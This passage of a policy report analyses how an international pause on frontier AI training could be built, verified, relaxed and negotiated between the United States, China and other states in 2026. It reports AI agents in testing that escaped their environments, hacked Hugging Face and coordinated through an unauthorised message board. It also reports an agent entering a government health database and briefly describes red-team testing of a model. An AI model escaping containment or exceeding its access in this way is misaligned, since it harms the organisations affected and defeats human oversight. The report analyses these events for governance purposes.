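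The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only treaty of its kind, would not fill the gap. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from the Council's own member states. Even then it would have no inspectors, and it exempts national security.

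The UN panel is a more promising start on a trusted scientific body. Its members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, and they include two scientists from the United States and two from China. But its mandate excludes military AI, and its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. As it stands, the panel has no right to enter a laboratory and could not tell governments when to lift a moratorium.

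Tanner and colleagues report that the panel has a three-year term. Its companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first brought all 193 UN member states together in Geneva in July 2026, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In the consultations beforehand, governments gave top priority to help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. A body deciding when frontier training could restart would need its members to give safety a higher priority than governments did in those consultations.

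### How long institutions take to build

President Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency in a speech to the UN on 8 December 1953, and the IAEA came into being on 29 July 1957 (IAEA's *History*). It had no facility under its safeguards until 1959, when a Japanese research reactor became the first, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The first inspection, of a small reactor in Norway, followed in 1962. The agency gained its central role in 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

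The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections did not stop Iraq from pursuing nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War or North Korea from hiding its own programme, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *International Atomic Energy Agency*. The agency worked on stronger measures from 1993 and found that some of them needed new legal authority. International Information Programs, a US government service, records that a committee began negotiating a protocol in June 1996 and the agency's board approved the text in May 1997. Each country then had to accept it separately.

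The EU's AI Act has moved from proposal to enforcement in a similar way. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024, with most of its duties due to take effect later. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028. Rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

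| Step | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's delay to its high-risk rules | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| UN panel, from resolution to first report | August 2025 | July 2026 | 11 months |
| Text of the stronger nuclear inspections | June 1996 | May 1997 | 11 months |
| AI Act, from proposal to law | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| IAEA, from proposal to founding | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
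| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| AI Act, from proposal to its last main rules | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| IAEA, from proposal to first inspection | December 1953 | 1962 | 8 to 9 years |
| IAEA, from proposal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1953 | March 1970 | 16 years 3 months |

Everything in the table took at least six months, and the quickest item is a decision to postpone rules. A pause as short as the one in the 2023 letter could produce a list of agreed tests or a common form for reporting incidents, if officials had drafted them beforehand.

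The steps that took under a year all relied on existing bodies. In two years, governments could probably give the UN panel a wider mandate, agree on how to test models and negotiate the text of an inspection agreement. At past speeds, two years would not be enough to set up a new agency and get it running.

Five years would not be generous either. Five years after Eisenhower's speech, the IAEA was 16 months old and had not carried out any inspections. Five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the AI Office had to wait more than three more months before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

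An AI treaty could move faster, partly because a moratorium needs inspectors from its first weeks. Under MIRI's draft, governments would have to register and gather large clusters of chips within 120 days. The staff who did this could later check that developers were complying with their licences. Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so some of the institutions would exist before the halt began.

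The science is harder to speed up. The EU's delay was partly meant to give its standards committee time to publish technical standards that tell developers how to comply (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). European officials approved the first of these standards only in 2026. Frontier AI would need standards for much less familiar dangers. Someone would also have to check that the rules worked. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

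### Four criteria for lifting the limits

Even with every institution in place, governments would need a way to decide when to end the pause. Lennart Finke studies this decision in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap training compute, and looks for a good relaxation condition, which would loosen or end the limits once met. He expects governments to raise the cap in steps.

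Finke judges each candidate condition by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try hard to satisfy it on paper. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. Governments will also want to preserve their sovereignty, so they need a way out if they change their minds about AI. Finally, they will trust a condition more if it has worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

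| Condition for lifting the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Low or medium |
| A fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
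| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. Finke gives no numerical weights, but simple ones show how the ranking works. If low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and the criteria count four, three, two and one times in his order, preparedness scores

4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 23

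An incident-free record scores 21, a fixed term 19 and withdrawal for extraordinary events 17. The score for an incident-free record looks too high, because Finke himself says such a record would be only weak evidence. The models in use during a pause would be weaker than those developers wanted to build next. Anyone who wanted the limits to stay could also cause an incident on purpose.

Preparedness is the most accurate candidate because it is the only one that directly measures whether people have dealt with the danger. A council of experts could assess it by estimating the chance that unrestricted development would lead to extinction within, say, 25 years. Some governments might not accept the estimate, just as they might not accept a mathematical proof of safety.

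The parties could instead name technical milestones, much as mathematicians publish lists of open problems. Finke considers mathematical proofs of safety, a model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal concepts, and a model that resists deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

In 2025, the developers of an AI model paid testers to find one input that would make it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. The testers worked for a total of 3,000 hours and none succeeded. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty milestone that required a model to survive "expert testing" would therefore need to specify how many people must attack it and for how long, or a developer could pass by hiring too few testers.

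Finke also considers a single global AI project, one of the conditions MIRI's researchers suggest. It would let the parties balance safety against speed without racing each other. But if the treaty required a particular country to join the project before the limits could be lifted, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

### Five years, with four months' notice

Finke recommends combining several of these conditions in an agreement that would last five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose terms for relaxing the limits. The terms would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

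Five years is about as long as the EU took to get from a proposal to enforcement, so the new organisation would have to work at least that fast. The plan also rewards obstruction, because a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to lapse.

Any party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. Companies have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so the members would be free to respond by the time the outside country's data centre was ready. In a study of 86 international agreements, only about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. If no outside country had a realistic chance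 of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

His calculation addresses the risk to members from outsiders, but less time also leaves them less protected against a member that withdraws. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and Miotti's requires six. A government that used its notice period to prepare could begin a large training run on the day its withdrawal took effect, since its chips and engineers would already be in place.

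A treaty clause that allows withdrawal over "extraordinary events" does not limit withdrawal much, because each government decides for itself what is extraordinary. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave its missile defence treaty with Russia, and President George W. Bush cited possible attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many other parties refused to recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

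### If the treaty does not say how it ends

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules for how treaties work. China is a party to it, and the United States accepts much of it as customary law without being a party.

Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. The parties to an AI moratorium could therefore lift it without an exit clause if they all became convinced that development was safe, but a single government that disagreed could prevent this.

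Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no provision on ending or withdrawal may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Governments would probably argue for years over whether an AI moratorium implies such a right. Its purpose is to prevent a danger that a single defector could cause, which suggests that it does not.

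A government can invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change would radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely case is an outside country that gains a real chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators already worry about that, and MIRI's draft includes measures against it, so a government could hardly call it unforeseen.

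New research might not meet the test either. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that advances in environmental knowledge helped justify ending a treaty on dams in the Danube. The court said that such advances were not completely unforeseen. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty because scientists had solved the control problem would face the same difficulty, since the parties would have signed the treaty hoping for a solution.

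These rules make it a poor choice for negotiators to omit withdrawal terms from the treaty. A government that cannot leave lawfully may refuse to join, or may join and then break the treaty.

### Whether the open-ended drafts have an exit plan

Critics can fairly say that a prohibition until safety is shown would require governments to give up large-scale AI development without setting out how they could resume it. MIRI's agreement allows a party to withdraw, but it has much less detail on how the parties would decide together that the work planned for the pause was finished.

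Scher and colleagues offer examples of conditions for ending the pause and call them "open to debate". The examples include a strong field of alignment research with years of success behind it, and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They also include firm controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a global project that proceeds with caution. Leaders might also want to solve mass unemployment or the concentration of power first. None of these conditions has a number or a date attached, and a determined opponent of AI could always find one that had not been met.

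Their defence is that nobody can write good conditions now. Negotiators in 2026 do not know which research will succeed, and a precise milestone could turn out to be irrelevant or easy to cheat. Finke reaches a similar conclusion and leaves the conditions to a new organisation. In the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed, he found time limits and withdrawal clauses, but no list of achievements that would end the whole treaty.

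He compares his plan to the ozone treaties. In a 1985 convention, governments promised to cooperate and study ozone depletion, and two years later they agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals that caused it. However, the 1985 convention restricted nothing, so industry could have carried on if the Montreal talks had failed. An AI moratorium would impose restrictions first, so they would stay in place if later talks failed, at least until any fixed term ran out.

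Leaving the conditions for later is therefore reasonable, but the treaty should still specify who decides, by what vote, and what happens if they cannot agree. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over changes, so either could keep the ceiling where it was, though the other could then withdraw. A gentler default would raise the ceiling by a small, fixed amount each year unless most parties objected. Under that rule, no single government could block the increases or speed them up.

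### Whether a pause removes the pressure to write rules

Governments often write rules because something has gone wrong. The discovery that Iraq had evaded inspectors led to the stronger nuclear protocol, though the text still took six years. During a moratorium, developers would release fewer alarming new systems, and politicians might turn to other problems. The United Nations panel describes a dilemma in which governments must act before they have good evidence or risk acting too late. A pause would allow time for better evidence, but governments could lose some of their urgency as the danger receded.

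It would not all disappear, because people would still be using existing models. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. Developers would also press governments to let them resume.

The EU's experience suggests that this commercial pressure could work for or against the rules. When its technical standards were not ready, the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties by 16 months, so companies that disliked the duties gained from the missing standards. According to Lawfare, the Commission had first proposed to link the delay to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for many of the rules. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

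If a moratorium lasted until the rules were ready, developers would lose money until the standards were finished. They would have a strong reason to help finish the standards, but also to make them lenient. If the pause ended on a fixed date whether or not the rules were ready, a developer that did not want a licensing system could gain by stalling until then.

Governments could reduce this risk by applying the new rules to existing models from the first day of the pause. Companies would then have to report incidents and admit auditors whether or not large training runs ever resumed. Regulators would have some years of practice on systems they already understood before a developer asked to start a large run.

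## Whether the United States, China and other states would agree

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the UN scientific panel's account, as summarised in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

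Until then, the evidence that AI might escape human control came mostly from forecasts and laboratory tests. This time the agents had attacked a real company while their developer was still testing them. The break-in also matters for Plan A, which relies on guarded data centres and AI monitors to contain expert-level systems. Those precautions would be much stricter than an ordinary test environment and might well have held, but a leading developer had clearly misjudged what its own agents could do.

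On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed a second case, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this happened in June but the government learned of it only in September.

Warnings from the AI industry also moved some governments. In NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compares AI companies with arms makers. He says his government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was already discussing AI with other leaders before they met at the UN.

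The American government opposed a global framework for AI before the break-in, and the events of July did not change its position. On 25 June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected such a framework and urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

### The United Nations in September

At the General Assembly that September, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 speeches. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

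On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint declaration. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) says 22 countries backed it, but the 22 initial signatures represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The 20 include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. By 25 September the number had risen to 26, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

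The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

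The third request comes closest to a moratorium, but crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting, where governments could agree to stop development or let the companies continue. The first request, for testing before deployment, would not prevent a break-in that happens during the tests, even though the leaders complained of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards".

The next day, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called in his farewell address for the "responsible pacing" of AI, which would mean a slowdown. He had recently named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with climate change and inequality. However, a Secretary-General cannot make any government slow down.

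President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI and wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). Gold notes that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different view.

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. That principle is close to a prohibition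 until safety is shown, but his requests to governments were much milder. He asked for common standards, quick incident reports and secure channels for sharing information about threats, which would still let companies judge their own evidence.

The Security Council can impose measures that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. At the meeting, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Beijing risks little by taking that position while Washington is certain to block any such oversight, so the position is weak evidence of what China would accept if the American position changed.

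### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made more progress in direct talks, although these began badly. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Trump had said the day before that "whoever wins AI, wins".

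Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit. Afterwards the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear how serious an incident must be for the channel to be used, or what each side would have to tell the other.

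The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House says both sides agreed to use it. The dialogue could therefore cover only chatbots and cyberattacks, and never whether to build systems that outperform the best humans.

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests. The precedent is encouraging, but the hotline did not limit any weapons, and the treaty followed five years of negotiations on a test ban. American and Chinese officials have not begun to negotiate limits on AI training.

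Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation to suppress AI, so the guardrails could be very weak.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite result, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Both statements limit how armed forces use AI, so companies could comply with them and still train models of any size.

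A new American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, three days after the Commerce Department announced it. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them.

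In December, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese government whether it agreed with Amodei's idea of a global pause. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected a pause in her reply on 8 December. She said that China had noted the remarks, that governments should improve their safeguards against loss of control, and that China supported a framework with broad consensus, worked out at the UN and in other multilateral forums. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) presents this as a call for global regulation, but her words, as given in Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), are more guarded.

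Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit any training run or to admit inspectors. Their leaders have another chance to discuss a moratorium in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but they also have to settle tariff cuts and decide what happens when their trade truce expires on 10 January.

### American politics

Some members of Congress want to go much further than the president. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban is stricter than MIRI's agreement, which governments could lift once satisfied that superintelligence was safe. The bill would also bind only the United States, so opponents could object that China would carry on. Still,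 the United States would need a national law of this kind to implement most of the proposed treaties.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few races, but strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

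A treaty is even harder. The Senate has to approve it by a two-thirds vote, so Democrats would need Republican support, and senators can't make a president negotiate or ratify one. Trump's term runs until January 2029. Plan A sets its hypothetical deal in 2029, which looks more realistic than a treaty in 2027 unless Trump changes his mind.

American voters are worried about AI, but the size of the majority depends on what pollsters ask:

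| Poll of Americans | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too slowly | 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% |

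The Quinnipiac figure comes from Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), and the October figures come from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The highest figure measures worry and includes people who are only "somewhat" concerned. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want better regulation rather than a halt. Only the Institute's question is about stopping, and its condition, scientific agreement, is easy to support. A question that mentioned the drawbacks of a pause, or the chance that China might cheat, would probably get a smaller majority.

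Majorities in both parties thought AI was moving too fast. A president who wanted a treaty could probably find public support for it, but so far that opinion has not been strong enough to make a reluctant president seek one.

### What stands in the way

China wants the UN to be the main forum for negotiations, which the United States rejects, preferring to deal with China directly. MIRI's draft, with its two-member Executive Council, would suit Washington better than Beijing, since Mao called for "true multilateralism". The two countries could get around this by settling the main terms privately and then taking the text to the UN, much as American and Soviet negotiators did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s.

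Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Chinese officials heard a proposal to slow down alongside a proposal to keep China behind, and the chip rule probably confirmed their suspicions. Bessent says that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence. Inspections are meant to reduce the need for trust, but each government first has to believe that the other wants a treaty for more than its own advantage.

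The American lead also makes a pause less attractive to Washington. Gan's illustrative payoffs, in which survival is worth 1 and full control over the future another 4, give a rough idea of how much. A joint pause with equal shares is worth 2.5 to each country. If the United States expects to end up with a share s of the control by racing, and the race carries a risk x of catastrophe, racing is worth

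(1 − x)(1 + 4s) − 0.8

A government certain of gaining full control would prefer the joint pause only if the risk of catastrophe was above 34%. If it expected three-quarters of the control, the threshold would fall to 17.5%, and if it expected half, it would prefer the pause at any level of risk. An administration that believes it is far ahead and thinks catastrophe unlikely would therefore refuse, but it might agree if either belief changed.

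The size of the US lead is disputed. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of AI chips. But Castillo and Chan write that, by some measures, Chinese models are as capable as American ones, and often cheaper to use. If the gap closed, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But Gan also finds that closely matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating, so the deal might be harder to keep. The best time for a treaty may be while the lead is small enough to worry Washington but still gives it time to react.

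Commercial interests, like the lead, weigh against agreeing to a moratorium. In his speech, Helberg treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth, and Chinese companies could also lose foreign customers. Letting companies keep selling existing models would reduce the losses but would not satisfy investors.

### What favours an agreement

A first agreement would be easier to negotiate than climate agreements have been. Only the United States and China would need to sign it, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The two presidents met three times in 2026 before the planned meeting in Miami, and their governments now have a dialogue in which officials could raise a moratorium.

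Both governments also have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. According to Castillo and Chan, the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for building the system for preventing and managing AI risks faster. China's ruling party depends on control, so it has little to gain from AI systems that nobody controls. American officials say less about this danger, but they agreed to a channel for AI incidents, which suggests they expect some that would matter to both countries.

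The chip rule could even help in negotiations. Under MIRI's draft, members could own advanced chips as long as inspectors supervised them, so the United States could offer to relax its controls in return for inspections. China would gain computing power it cannot easily buy now, and the United States would learn where that power was. The offer would be less valuable if China soon made enough good chips itself. Bessent already reports few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China may buy under licence.

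These advantages make an agreement possible but not likely soon. A frightening incident could change that quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis helped to do for the test ban, but the Hugging Face break-in was not frightening enough.

### What other countries could do without them

A smaller group of states has already agreed to cooperate on AI safety. On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to the text in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of testing methods and results. They also accepted safety standards overseen by national authorities, with independent evaluators.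 Google and SpaceX were not among the initial signatories. Three days later, Britain and Norway issued a statement on working together on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Although the United States and China stayed out of the coalition, their officials could benefit from its work. If the coalition defined "serious incident" and tested the definition on real cases, American and Chinese officials could adopt it for their own channel, which has no public definition of the term.

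A coalition could also restrict access to its markets. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements, to license development as well as release, and to halt work on AI that improves itself. The EU could go beyond its current fines and bar any company that ran forbidden training anywhere in the world. A company might comply to keep its European customers, or it might leave, and those customers would lose access to some of the best models. The American government would probably retaliate with tariffs, since Trump has promised not to allow strong regulation.

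The Netherlands has more leverage, because it could stop ASML from exporting its chip-printing machines. That would delay new chip factories everywhere. Existing factories and data centres would keep running, though, so this would slow the growth of computing power without stopping any training. The Netherlands is very unlikely to try this alone, because ASML depends on American parts and a small country would be taking on both superpowers at once.

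Members could more easily ban large training runs on their own territory, but the effect would be small. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada would have to stop or move, while the leading American and Chinese developers carried on at home.

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines shows that a coalition can win wide support without the great powers, but may lose members that feel threatened by a country outside it. Canada and Norway helped lead the negotiations, and more than 160 countries joined, although the United States, China and Russia stayed out. Finland, which launched the September declaration on AI with Norway, withdrew from the treaty in January 2026 because it feared an attack by Russia, which had never given up its mines.
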